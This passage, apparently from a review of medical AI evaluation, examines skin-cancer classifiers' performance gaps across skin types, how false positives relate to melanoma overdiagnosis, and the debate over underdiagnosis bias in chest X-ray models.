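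Dominique and colleagues had so few patients with darker skin that they compared only types I and II, and they found no significant difference in AUROC. If the labels were scrambled, they would have been very unlikely to find one. In the original study, ADAE's AUROC was 0.746 for type I and 0.872 for type II. After adjustment for age and sex, specificity was 22% for type I and 47% for type III, so the false alarm rate was highest in patients with the lightest skin. Sun damage may partly explain this, since ADAE raised more false alarms on sun-damaged skin. But the type I results come from 16 melanomas and 30 benign lesions, and the sensitivity of 88% has an interval of 62% to 98%.

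### How many diseased patients a group needs

For a reasonably large group, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity extends this far on either side:

half-width = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

Here s is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of diseased patients in the group, not the total number of patients. The formula for specificity is the same, except that s is the observed specificity and n is the number of healthy patients.

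The difference between two groups is less certain than either group's figure alone, because both figures contribute error. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.96 × √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂). If one group is much smaller than the other, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, and adding patients to the larger one barely reduces it.

| Diseased patients per group | Interval around a sensitivity of 90% | Margin on a difference between two such groups |
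|---|---|---|
| 35 | 80% to 100% | ±14 points |
| 300 | 87% to 93% | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | ±3 points |

Halving the width of a confidence interval requires four times as many patients. With 35 diseased patients in each group, a study could easily miss a real gap in sensitivity of ten percentage points.

This formula is inaccurate for very small groups and when sensitivity is close to 100%. For three out of three, it gives an interval with a width of zero. ADAE found 92 of 95 melanomas, for which the formula gives an interval of 93.3% to 100.4%. Marchetti and colleagues report 91.1% to 98.9%, which matches the Wilson formula, a better approximation that never goes above 100%.

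Recruiting more patients in the usual way would not solve the problem, so researchers who want precise figures have to seek out patients with dark skin who have the disease. At the rate it found melanomas in type IV skin, PROVE-AI would have needed about 60,000 biopsied lesions to collect 300 of them. It would have needed far more for the darkest skin, where melanoma is much rarer. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) cites annual melanoma rates of 22 per 100,000 in people with lighter skin and 0.9 per 100,000 in people with darker skin.

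### Diverse Dermatology Images

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues at Stanford introduced the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022). They describe it as the first public dataset to combine diverse skin tones with expert curation and diagnoses confirmed by pathology. It contains 656 ordinary clinical photographs, grouped by skin type into I–II, III–IV and V–VI. *DermDiff* (2025), which used DDI as a test set, reports that 171 of the images are malignant and 485 benign.

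Daneshjou and colleagues tested three existing classifiers and the combined judgement of a panel of dermatologists. Lotfinia and colleagues later collected the performance gaps between the lightest and darkest skin-type groups. Sensitivity and AUROC were lower in the darkest group.

| | Sensitivity gap | FPR gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All diseases** | | | |
| ModelDerm | 29 points | 14 points | 0.09 |
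| DeepDerm | 46 points | 30 points | 0.11 |
| HAM10000 model | 4 points | 0 points | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists | 44 points | 19 points | 0.13 |
| **Common diseases only** | | | |
| ModelDerm | 20 points | 11 points | 0.02 |
| DeepDerm | 40 points | 29 points | 0.09 |
| HAM10000 model | 4 points | 0 points | 0.13 |
| Dermatologists | 31 points | 18 points | 0.01 |

Across all diseases, the sensitivity gaps for ModelDerm, DeepDerm and the dermatologists are too large to be chance, but their size is very uncertain. The smaller of the two groups has only 48 malignant images, so one image changes its sensitivity by about two percentage points, and the margin of error on a gap is up to plus or minus 20 points. DeepDerm's true gap could plausibly be from 26 to 66 points. Among common diseases, the smaller group has only 16 malignant images, the margin is up to 35 points, and ModelDerm's gap of 20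 points is not statistically significant. The public DDI data also lacks patient identifiers, so readers can't tell whether several images come from one patient, which would make the results even less certain.

False positive rates are probably lower for darker skin. If DeepDerm had missed far more cancers in dark skin and also raised far more false alarms there, its AUROC would have dropped by much more than 0.11. It more likely gave lower scores to both malignant and benign lesions on dark skin. The dermatologists' results for common diseases fit this pattern especially well, because the dermatologists ranked lesions almost equally well in both groups but missed many more cancers in dark skin at their threshold for calling a lesion malignant.

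The HAM10000 model, named after a widely used public collection of dermoscopic images, has the smallest error-rate gaps and the largest AUROC gap. The small error-rate gaps aren't reassuring, because the model's error rates were similar across skin types only because it called almost everything benign. Lotfinia and colleagues also calculated the differences that chance alone would produce at the model's overall rates. These are so small that the model must have flagged hardly any benign images, and it probably found fewer than one in ten of the malignant ones.

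These were early models, and their gaps are not an estimate of how current models perform. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* notes that targeted further training reduced the difference even at the time. The dermatologists' results also showed a gap.

### A pooled difference of 0.07

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined results from 18 studies, six of which reported performance by skin type. The pooled AUROC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI (p < 0.01).

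If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, and each group had its own threshold set for 95% sensitivity, those AUROCs would correspond to specificities of about 54% and 36%, a serious difference. But the meta-analysis does not give sensitivity and specificity by skin type, so it can't show how error rates would differ between the groups at a shared threshold.

The 0.07 difference in AUROC between skin types is also uncertain. Tjiu and Lu give no confidence interval for either pooled value in their results. They describe the subgroup analyses as exploratory and did not adjust for having run several. AUROC also differed more by setting than by skin type, at 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 with smartphones. If images of darker skin came more often from smartphones, part of the difference between skin types would be due to the setting.

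When a study did not record Fitzpatrick types, Tjiu and Lu's method also allowed them to infer the types from descriptions such as "Asian" or from the country. They give Taiwan as an example of types III to IV, a range that spans both of their groups. They required a verifiable AUROC for each group, so they may have inferred types for few or none of the six studies, but the paper does not make clear which, if any.

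### Lighter and darker skin in Bogotá

Morales-Forero and colleagues report specificity as well as sensitivity. They trained five standard networks on the HAM10000 dataset and tested them on 165 dermoscopic images from Bogotá, only some of which had a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. They give rates and group totals rather than counts, but for one network, ResNet50, the malignant and benign counts can be calculated from the rates.

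| ResNet50 | Types I–III | Types IV–VI |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant images | 79 | 19 |
| Benign images | 28 | 39 |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 79% |
| Specificity | 71% | 59% |
| PPV | 90% | 48% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Morales-Forero and colleagues emphasise the PPV, which they call precision, because it has the largest and most significant gap. Most of that gap arises because malignant lesions made up 74% of the images of lighter skin and 33% of the images of darker skin. If 74% of the darker-skin images had also been malignant, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the PPV for darker skin would have been 84%, and the gap would have shrunk from 41 points to about five.

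The paper also treats low PPV as low sensitivity, interpreting the lower PPV in darker skin as a greater tendency to misclassify cancers as benign.

Sensitivity and specificity were both lower in darker skin, but these differences are weak evidence of worse performance. The 79% sensitivity in darker skin means that 15 of 19 cancers were detected, and the interval for the 10-point gap in sensitivity runs from 10 points in favour of darker skin to 29 points against it.

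The published p-values are too small. For sensitivity, the paper reports p = 0.095, which is the result if all 107 and 58 images are counted as malignant. Counting only the 79 and 19 images that were malignant gives a p-value of about 0.26. The specificity test has the same problem, and correcting it raises p from 0.104 to about 0.29. For MobileNetV2, another of the five networks, the paper marks a specificity gap of 19 points as significant, with p = 0.017, but using only the benign images gives a p-value of about 0.11.

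### Why a non-significant gap is not equality

A correct p-value of 0.26 does not show that ResNet50 works equally well in darker skin. A significance test measures how surprising the observed gap would be if the true gap were zero. When a group is small, even a large gap is unsurprising, so a non-significant result may only reflect the lack of data.

In PROVE-AI, ADAE's specificity after adjustment for age and sex was 47% in both type III and type IV skin, against 22% in type I. The difference from type I was significant for type III (p = 0.002) but not for type IV (p = 0.28). Type III had 183 benign lesions and type IV had only 19, and the adjusted interval for type IV ran from 2% to 92%. It would be wrong to conclude from these tests that type IV resembles type I while type III does not.

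Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight newer models on about 5,000 images from DDI and a larger collection called Fitzpatrick17k. They found no significant difference by skin type in AUROC, sensitivity or FPR. They also report the smallest AUROC gap that would have been significant before correcting for the number of tests, and the median was 0.074. The difference of 0.07 in Tjiu and Lu's meta-analysis would therefore usually not have been significant in their study, so the two results are compatible.

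To show that two groups have similar error rates, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose the margin is five percentage points and the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups. Even if the observed sensitivities are identical, each group needs about 280 diseased patients for the interval to fit inside the margin. For an 80% chance that it fits, each group needs about 760. None of the datasets in this section has close to that many diseased patients with dark skin.

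### Pooling types V and VI

Because images of types V and VI are scarce, researchers usually combine the two types, and they may still have to merge datasets. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) merged DDI with Fitzpatrick17k to get enough images of darker skin. After diagnoses that did not suit the task were removed, 2,110 images remained, 216 of them in the combined V–VI group.

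Pooling types V and VI narrows the confidence interval, but the pooled sensitivity may describe neither type. Suppose a classifier finds 36 of 40 cancers in type V and 4 of 8 in type VI. The pooled sensitivity is 40 of 48, or 83%, which looks acceptable but hides that the classifier missed half the cancers in the darkest skin. Reporting type VI separately would give an imprecise estimate, since the interval around 4 of 8 runs from 16% to 84%, but it would alert readers to a possible problem and let later researchers add their own cases. A study can print the counts for each type beside the pooled rate. DDI's published labels do not allow this because they give only the combined groups.

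The boundaries also differ between studies. DDI puts type IV with type III, while the meta-analysis and the Bogotá study put it with types V and VI. A result for "darker skin" in Bogotá could come largely from patients with type IV skin, so it may be weak evidence about type VI.

### When raters disagree about skin type

Even the number of dark-skinned patients in a dataset can depend on how skin type is labelled. *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias* (2024) reports that the ISIC archive contains no images of types V or VI. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) estimated skin type from the colour of the pixels around each lesion and assigned 1,407 of 17,728 ISIC images, or 8%, to those two types. Some of these patients may have dark skin that nobody recorded, while others may have had a tan or been photographed in poor light. Pixel colour alone cannot distinguish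 these cases, so the 1,407 images are not a reliable test group.

A person or a program that looks at the whole picture does not necessarily do much better. Goyal, Adio and colleagues (2026), in *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label figures from orthopaedic journals and compared its labels with a dermatologist's. GPT-4o and the dermatologist agreed on the exact Fitzpatrick type in 46% of 129 figures. Grouping the types as I–II, III–IV and V–VI raised agreement to 67%, but much of that agreement arose because most figures showed light skin. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.22. GPT-4o put about six figures in the darkest group, and the dermatologist put four.

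Mislabelling skin type distorts the measured sensitivity for a small group more than for a large one. Suppose a test set has 900 cancers in lighter skin, of which a classifier finds 90%, and 100 in darker skin, of which it finds 70%. Raters label 5% of the lighter-skinned patients as dark and 20% of the darker-skinned patients as light. The group labelled dark now has 125 cancers, 45 of them from patients with lighter skin, and its measured sensitivity is 77%. Sensitivity in the group labelled light is still almost 90%, so the measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of the true 20.

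This calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. That may be false when raters judge skin type from the same photograph that the classifier receives. An underexposed photograph can make light skin look dark and also hide the features of a melanoma. The classifier's failures on bad photographs would then count as failures on dark skin, and the measured gap could be larger than the true one. Collecting more images would not correct either error, but measuring skin colour separately, at the clinic visit, would avoid the one that comes from using the same photograph.

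## What low specificity does and does not say about overdiagnosis

Dominique and colleagues treated ADAE's many false alarms as a sign of overdiagnosis. In cancer medicine, overdiagnosis more narrowly means diagnosing a lesion that meets the accepted criteria for cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death. ADAE's lower specificity in older patients is therefore only indirect evidence about overdiagnosis.

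### False positives, unnecessary biopsies and overdiagnosis

A patient with a false positive may have a biopsy, a scar and some anxious days, but the matter usually ends when the pathologist finds no melanoma in the tissue.

A false positive need not lead to an unnecessary biopsy, because the doctor can overrule the classifier or photograph the lesion again in three months. Some false positives lead to useful biopsies, such as those of the 22 skin cancers other than melanoma that ADAE flagged in PROVE-AI. Doctors also perform unnecessary biopsies without a classifier. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, studied 792 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. Dermatologists had suspected melanoma in 134 lesions where the local pathologist then ruled it out. The paper calls these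 cases both avoidable biopsies and overdiagnosis.

Overdiagnosis in the narrower sense begins when the pathologist reports a melanoma. The patient then has wider surgery and years of check-ups, and may have trouble getting life insurance. Nobody can tell which patients are overdiagnosed, because surgery removes the lesion, and a patient who never needed the surgery then looks the same as one who was cured by it.

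### False positives per melanoma found

Suppose a classifier assesses 10,000 lesions, of which 200 (2%) are melanomas. At 95% sensitivity it finds 190 and misses 10. Suppose also that half of the melanomas would never have caused harm, and that the classifier finds these as often as the rest. The first two columns below use specificities of 71% and 79%, those of ADAE and the third-place model on ISIC 2020.

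| Per 10,000 lesions | Specificity 71% | Specificity 79% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Found, but would never have caused harm | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| False positives | 2,842 | 2,058 | 0 |
| False positives per melanoma found | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| False positives per harmful melanoma found | 30 | 22 | 0 |

Raising the specificity from 71% to 79% spares 784 patients a false alarm, but the number of overdiagnosed patients stays at 95, even at perfect specificity. Overdiagnosed melanomas count as true positives because researchers judge the classifier against the pathologist's diagnosis. That diagnosis was the reference standard for suspected melanomas in all 11 prospective studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed.

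A classifier that flagged only harmful melanomas would score badly on a test that counts every melanoma as a positive case. If the test included 100 harmful and 100 harmless melanomas, and the classifier flagged 95 of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, its measured sensitivity would be 47.5% (95 of 200).

The number of false positives per melanoma found equals (1 − PPV) / PPV, so it too depends on how common melanoma is. In PROVE-AI, where 16% of the lesions were melanomas, ADAE produced only 3.3 false positives per melanoma found. Like PPV, this ratio was better in older patients, at 2.9 for those aged 65 and over and 4.2 for those under 65. But every melanoma found counts as a benefit in this ratio, including any that would never have caused harm.

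### How more biopsies can mean more overdiagnosis

Every lesion in the worked example has a fixed label, so the additional false positives cannot add overdiagnosis. In a clinic, false positives and overdiagnosis can be connected.

One link between low specificity and overdiagnosis is the decision threshold. Lowering it reduces specificity, and the extra melanomas the classifier then finds are likely to be faint, early ones. Many will be in situ, meaning confined to the top layer of the skin. *New Primary and Secondary Prevention Measures for Cutaneous Melanoma* (Palau–del–Valle, Bendala–Tufanisco and López–Ruiz, 2026) describes a Canadian test in which an AI system found 11 of 17 malignant lesions. All six that it missed were melanomas in situ, which dermatologists and pathologists had also found difficult. A threshold low enough to catch those six would catch more melanomas in situ, the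 kind most prone to overdiagnosis.

The other connection is that a benign label can change after a biopsy. Most of the benign lesions in the ISIC 2020 training set were never biopsied, and pathologists would call some lesions like these melanoma if they were. In the German study, local pathologists had diagnosed melanoma in 41 (8%) of the 520 lesions that an expert panel later judged to be something else. The rate should be much lower for ordinary moles, but even at 1%, the 784 additional biopsies in the example would produce about eight more melanoma diagnoses, each leading to surgery. Such a diagnosis is a misdiagnosis if the pathologist clearly made a mistake, but when experts disagree about the lesion, it is hard to say whether it is misdiagnosis or overdiagnosis.

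Evidence from ordinary skin checks supports the connection. Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues (2026), in *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ*, cite an Australian cohort in which people who had skin examinations went on to have more biopsies and more melanoma diagnoses, especially in situ, than people who did not. Part of the difference could be because people at higher risk may be more likely to have their skin checked.

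How doctors use a classifier can affect overdiagnosis more than its specificity does. Even DermaSensor, a skin cancer device with a specificity of 20.7%, could not add to overdiagnosis if doctors used it only on lesions they had already decided to biopsy, as in PROVE-AI.

### Adamson and Welch on the missing gold standard

Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that more accurate classifiers will not solve the problem of overdiagnosis, because cancer has no gold standard to train them on. Patients and doctors care whether a tumour will go on to cause symptoms or death, but a pathologist judges how the cells and surrounding tissue look at a single moment. A classifier trained on those judgements learns to reproduce them. Its diagnoses will be more consistent than a person's, but they "won't necessarily be closer to the truth" (quoted in Healthcare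 IT News). Adamson and Welch also expect faster, cheaper analysis to increase overdiagnosis by increasing the number of patients and tissue samples examined.

Pathologists disagree about early melanoma. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, sent slides from 240 skin biopsies to 187 American pathologists and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three experts.

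| Experts' verdict | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 92% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 25% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 40% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 43% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% |

When pathologists saw the same slides again at least eight months later, they repeated only 60% of their own diagnoses in the category that includes melanoma in situ. The test contained a much larger share of difficult lesions than a normal caseload. Elmore and colleagues estimate that in ordinary practice the experts would confirm 83% of pathologists' diagnoses, and that 8.0% would overstate the severity and 9.2% would understate it. Since the errors are about equally common in both directions, the disagreement is good evidence that the labels are uncertain, but not that they are too severe.

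Adamson and Welch propose that several pathologists judge each training biopsy and that the classifier learn a third label, for lesions on which the pathologists disagree, in addition to unanimous "cancer" and unanimous "not cancer". In an opinion article for the Miami Herald, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they suggest that doctors and patients could consider less invasive treatment for lesions with the third label.

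The German study gives an idea of how large the middle category might be. Its eight expert pathologists agreed unanimously on 53.5% of the lesions, and on 10 of the 73 that they labelled melanoma in situ. Some of the disagreements were about whether a melanoma had become invasive, so fewer than the remaining 46.5% of lesions would fall between "cancer" and "not cancer". A larger panel would disagree more often, so the category's size would depend partly on the number of pathologists.

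The third label would let classifiers mark doubtful cases, but it would not identify overdiagnosis. All eight pathologists may recognise a melanoma that grows too slowly to do harm, yet disagree about one that would have killed the patient. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) proposes using a proxy closely correlated with clinical outcomes when there is no gold standard. Such a proxy is hard to validate for early melanoma because doctors remove nearly every lesion they diagnose, so they rarely learn how it would have progressed.

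### Rising diagnoses, flat mortality and the replies

The main evidence for overdiagnosis comes from national statistics. American melanoma diagnoses have risen sixfold since the mid-1970s, while mortality stayed flat for decades and fell only recently, according to Undark's *Are We Screening Too Much for Skin Cancer?* (2021). Adamson argues there that sunlight cannot explain the rise, because exposure to ultraviolet light only roughly doubles the risk of melanoma. Even if nobody had been sunburnt in the 1970s and everybody were today, diagnoses would only have doubled.

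Greco and colleagues report that diagnoses of melanoma in situ in Denmark rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019, with no significant trend in melanoma deaths. Biopsies had more than doubled by 2011. Greco and colleagues also cite data from Australia, the United States and Scotland in which patients with melanoma in situ were, on average, at least as old as patients with invasive melanoma. If every in situ melanoma became invasive, the in situ patients should be younger.

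Mortality could also have stayed flat because dangerous melanoma became more common while earlier detection and better treatment saved more patients. But effective drugs for advanced melanoma are too recent to account for the earlier decades, so earlier detection would have had to cancel out the rise almost exactly throughout those decades. That is possible but seems unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

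Martin Weinstock, an epidemiologist and dermatologist at Brown University, accepts in Undark that some overdiagnosis occurs but thinks melanoma itself has also become more common. He points out that studies of sun exposure depend on people's memories, so the doubling of risk is uncertain. He also considers too many biopsies and misleading diagnoses acceptable in exchange for fewer deaths. Bruce Thiers, then president of the American Academy of Dermatology, called removing a suspicious spot a small burden in exchange for peace of mind. In Dermatology Times, the dermatologist Desai argues that doctors cannot know which melanomas will spread before they remove them. These are reasons to tolerate overdiagnosis, and they have little bearing on how common it is. Weinstock's argument for tolerating it also depends on whether the additional diagnoses prevent deaths.

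Reviewers disagree about what one of the largest screening studies found, which covered about 600,000 American patients in primary care. Screening was associated with more diagnoses of thin melanoma. Greco and colleagues write that thicker melanomas did not become less common, but Palau-del-Valle and colleagues write that they did. This discrepancy is serious because a reduction in thick melanomas is what would justify the additional diagnoses.

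Estimates of the amount of overdiagnosis vary widely:

- *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA* (2024) put it at 49.7% of melanomas in white men and 64.6% in white women in 2018. For melanoma in situ, the figures were 89.4% and 85.4%.
- Adamson, Suarez and Welch (2022), in *Estimating Overdiagnosis of Melanoma Using Trends Among Black and White Patients*, had arrived at about 60% for white Americans.
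- An Australian analysis cited by Greco and colleagues estimated 67% to 76% for melanoma in situ.
- A review of 28 studies found estimates from 29% to 60% for melanoma overall.

The 2024 study compared the lifetime risk of a melanoma diagnosis in 1975 and 2018. For melanoma in situ in white men, that risk rose from 0.17% to 2.7%. If none of the rise reflected real danger, 94% of the 2018 diagnoses would be overdiagnoses. Adjusting for longer lives and other real causes lowers this to 89.4%. That estimate depends on the size of the adjustments, and it is too high if sun exposure did more harm than researchers think. Adamson told Dermatology Times that the 2022 study also depended on its assumptions, because it used Black Americans as the standard of comparison, and that researchers need several methods to approximate the true figure.

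*Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* gives reasons why estimates of overdiagnosis differ. Researchers have trouble finding unscreened populations for comparison, and they do not know how untreated early melanomas develop or how many years earlier screening leads to a diagnosis. The exact percentages are very uncertain, but the evidence that overdiagnosis is common, especially for melanoma in situ, is fairly strong.

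Survival after treatment is weaker evidence of overdiagnosis. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes almost 1,000 patients under 44 with a very early form of invasive melanoma, none of whom died of it within seven years. The paper calls this direct evidence, but timely surgery for dangerous melanomas could have produced the same result.

### Measuring overdiagnosis by age and sex

A group's false positive rate is a poor substitute for measuring overdiagnosis in that group. ADAE flags a smaller share of benign lesions in women than in men, but the 2024 American study estimated that a larger share of women's melanomas were overdiagnosed. *An epidemiologic analysis of melanoma overdiagnosis in the United States, 1975–2017* (2021) also found relatively more overdiagnosis in women. Those estimates describe ordinary care without ADAE, but they show that the group with the lower false positive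 rate can have relatively more overdiagnosis.

Cirillo (2025), in *Global epidemiological trends in the incidence and mortality for melanoma*, notes that overdiagnosis can be seen only at the population level. A convincing study of a classifier would therefore randomise clinics to use it or not and compare results within each age and sex group. Biopsies per 1,000 patients would be available first and would show which groups have more biopsies because of the classifier, but researchers would need later outcomes to distinguish useful early detection from overdiagnosis.

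| Compared with clinics not using the classifier | Useful early detection | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| In situ and thin melanomas | More at first | More |
| Thick melanomas | Fewer after some years | No change |
| Total melanomas after long follow-up | About the same | Still more |
| Deaths from melanoma | Fewer | No change |

The total number of diagnoses helps measure overdiagnosis because early detection only makes a diagnosis earlier. As *Increased Early Cancer Diagnosis* explains, the cumulative number of cancers in a screened group should eventually be close to the number in everyone else. Suppose clinics using the classifier diagnose 500 melanomas in older men over three years, and an equal-sized comparison group has 350. If the gap of 150 narrows to 60 over the following years, those 60 are probably overdiagnoses, or 12% of the 500. The calculation fails if the comparison clinics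 start using the classifier during follow-up.

Mortality would be the most important outcome and the hardest to measure, since few patients die of melanoma and any benefit could take a decade to appear. Overall mortality can also hide differences between groups. The 1975–2017 analysis found long-term declines in melanoma deaths among younger Americans even though the national rate was flat. For AI tools, Greco and colleagues find little direct population-level evidence on either melanoma in situ or mortality. Nobody can yet say how much overdiagnosis ADAE would cause in any age group.

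### Why older patients are more exposed

Whether a melanoma is overdiagnosed depends on the patient's remaining life as well as on the tumour. A melanoma that would take 15 years to cause symptoms is overdiagnosed if the patient would die of something else before then. If a 50-year-old has a 95% chance of living another 15 years, the chance of overdiagnosis is 5%. If an 80-year-old has a 20% chance of living that long, the chance of overdiagnosis is 80%, even though neither the pathologist nor the classifier can distinguish the two lesions.

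In Haggenmüller and colleagues' data, the panel diagnosed melanoma in situ in 13% of suspicious lesions from patients aged 55 and over and 3% of those from younger patients. A classifier that flags more lesions in older people, as ADAE does, could therefore lead to more biopsies in the group where a biopsy is more likely to find melanoma in situ.

Age alone is still a bad reason to ignore a positive call. *Incidence and mortality trends of primary cutaneous melanoma*, a 50-year study of a Minnesota county, found the highest incidence in men aged 61 and over, and some of their melanomas grow fast and are lethal. Doctors can also reduce the harm after diagnosis. American guidelines cited by Greco and colleagues allow creams or active surveillance instead of surgery for some patients with melanoma in situ, particularly those with other serious illnesses or a limited life expectancy.

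## Missed findings on chest X-rays and the dispute over their cause

ADAE's largest gap was in false alarms, which were most common in older patients. The best-known study of chest X-rays instead found missed disease, mostly in the young. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that its models classified ill patients as healthy more often if the patients were under 20, female, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes. Two critiques in the same journal argued a year later that the study could not establish the cause of these gaps. Later experiments partly support both the original finding and the criticism.

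### The 2021 study

The images came from three public collections.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used each collection separately and then all 707,626 images together. (They give the patients in the combined set as 129,819, which is the total for the first two hospitals only.)

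The diagnoses came from software that read the radiologists' reports and marked which diseases each one mentioned. An image counted as "no finding" if the software marked no disease as definitely present. An image whose report mentioned only a possible pneumonia therefore counted as healthy.

The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on each collection, using only the images, and tested it on other patients from the same hospitals. They set one threshold for everybody, choosing the one that maximised the F1 score for "no finding":

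F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 gives the two kinds of error equal weight, although the paper focuses mainly on triage, where missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm. A hospital would probably choose a threshold that missed fewer patients, and the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller at that threshold.

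Only MIMIC-CXR recorded race and insurance, and about 100,000 of its images lacked them. The model usually missed disease even more often in patients who belonged to two of the affected groups. It missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women, and most often in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest of these combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates of missed disease, so a shortage of training images is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

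The study's confidence intervals come from five training runs tested on the same patients, so they show how much the results vary between runs but not how much they would vary with other patients. Lotfinia and colleagues later estimated the variation between samples of patients. Across four groups defined by race and sex, the highest and lowest rates of missed disease in MIMIC-CXR differed by 12.2 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 1.7 points, or 3.6 after allowing for patients with several images.

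Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the combined set. In ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small numbers may partly explain this, since the estimate for the over-80s relied on only 37 images. The NIH hospital also admits patients only if they have an illness that its researchers are studying.

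The age gap also appears in a newer type of model, trained on images and text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested such a model and found that, in MIMIC-CXR, its rates of missed disease for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

### A false positive that means missed disease

Error rates for the label "no finding" have the opposite meaning from those of a melanoma classifier, because a positive call indicates health rather than disease. A false positive is therefore a missed finding.

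| | Report lists a disease | Report lists none |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls "no finding" | False positive: missed disease | True positive |
| Model does not | True negative | False negative: false alarm |

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, show how the term "false positive" can confuse readers when the label is "no finding". They set separate thresholds for "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), each with an overall FPR of 20%. In MIMIC-CXR, the FPR for Black patients was 25% for "no finding" and 15% for effusion. The first rate looks worse than average and the second better, but in both cases the model called Black patients healthy more readily. It more often missed disease of any kind in them, and it missed 21% of their effusions, compared with 16% in White patients.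 For "no finding", writing "ill patients called healthy" instead of "false positives" would avoid the confusion.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms (which they call "overdiagnosis"), and argued that this pattern is consistent only with selective underdiagnosis. They are right that a model that was simply noisier for some groups would make more errors of both kinds for them. But the same pattern would appear if the model's scores were shifted between groups to match a real difference in risk.

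The direction of the gap also depends on which patients are in the denominator. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated the share of "no finding" calls that were wrong, which tended to be lower for women and younger patients. Glocker and colleagues' rates for MIMIC-CXR imply a similar reversal by race. The model missed a larger share of ill Black patients than of ill White patients, but about 36% of its "no finding" calls were wrong for Black patients, compared with about 39% for White patients.

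### The objections of 2022

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made the general point in the title of their paper, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) named possible factors in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. They did not claim that the models were fair, but argued that differences in age, disease prevalence and label quality could each produce gaps, and that the study could not separate these causes.

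In CheXpert, 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40 were labelled "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%. Such differences can affect a network's scores, because it can learn that young people's X-rays are more likely to show no disease. At a shared threshold, it will then miss more of the young people who are ill. Glocker and colleagues saw signs of this in a plot of their network's internal features, where younger patients clustered towards "no finding".

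*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) fits this account. For the "no finding" label in MIMIC-CXR, the models missed disease more often in Black patients than in White patients at a fixed threshold, but AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups. AUROC was much lower in older patients, yet they were not the age group with the most missed disease.

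Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated the objection about prevalence, writing that a group whose disease is missed more often is at a disadvantage even if that is because the disease is rarer in the group. This is a good answer about harm, but the remedy still depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that developers can correct for age and prevalence by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, but if the labels are wrong, they need to have the images relabeled.

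### Errors in the labels

When the creators of CheXpert compared the software's "no finding" labels with radiologists' annotations, the F1 score was 0.76. Even random labeling errors can create a gap between groups in the rate of missed disease. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong in every group and that a model is perfect. Some healthy patients are then labeled as having disease, and when the model correctly reports "no finding" for them, the result counts as missed disease. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test set, 29% of White patients' images and 36% of Black patients' images had no finding. The perfect model would then appear to miss 4.3% of disease in White patients and 5.9% in Black patients. This gap of 1.6 points is in the same direction as the real one but is much smaller.

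Random errors in the labels may be more common in some groups than in others. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites evidence that chest X-ray labels are least reliable in the oldest patients. It also notes that random errors can make a model look worse than it is.

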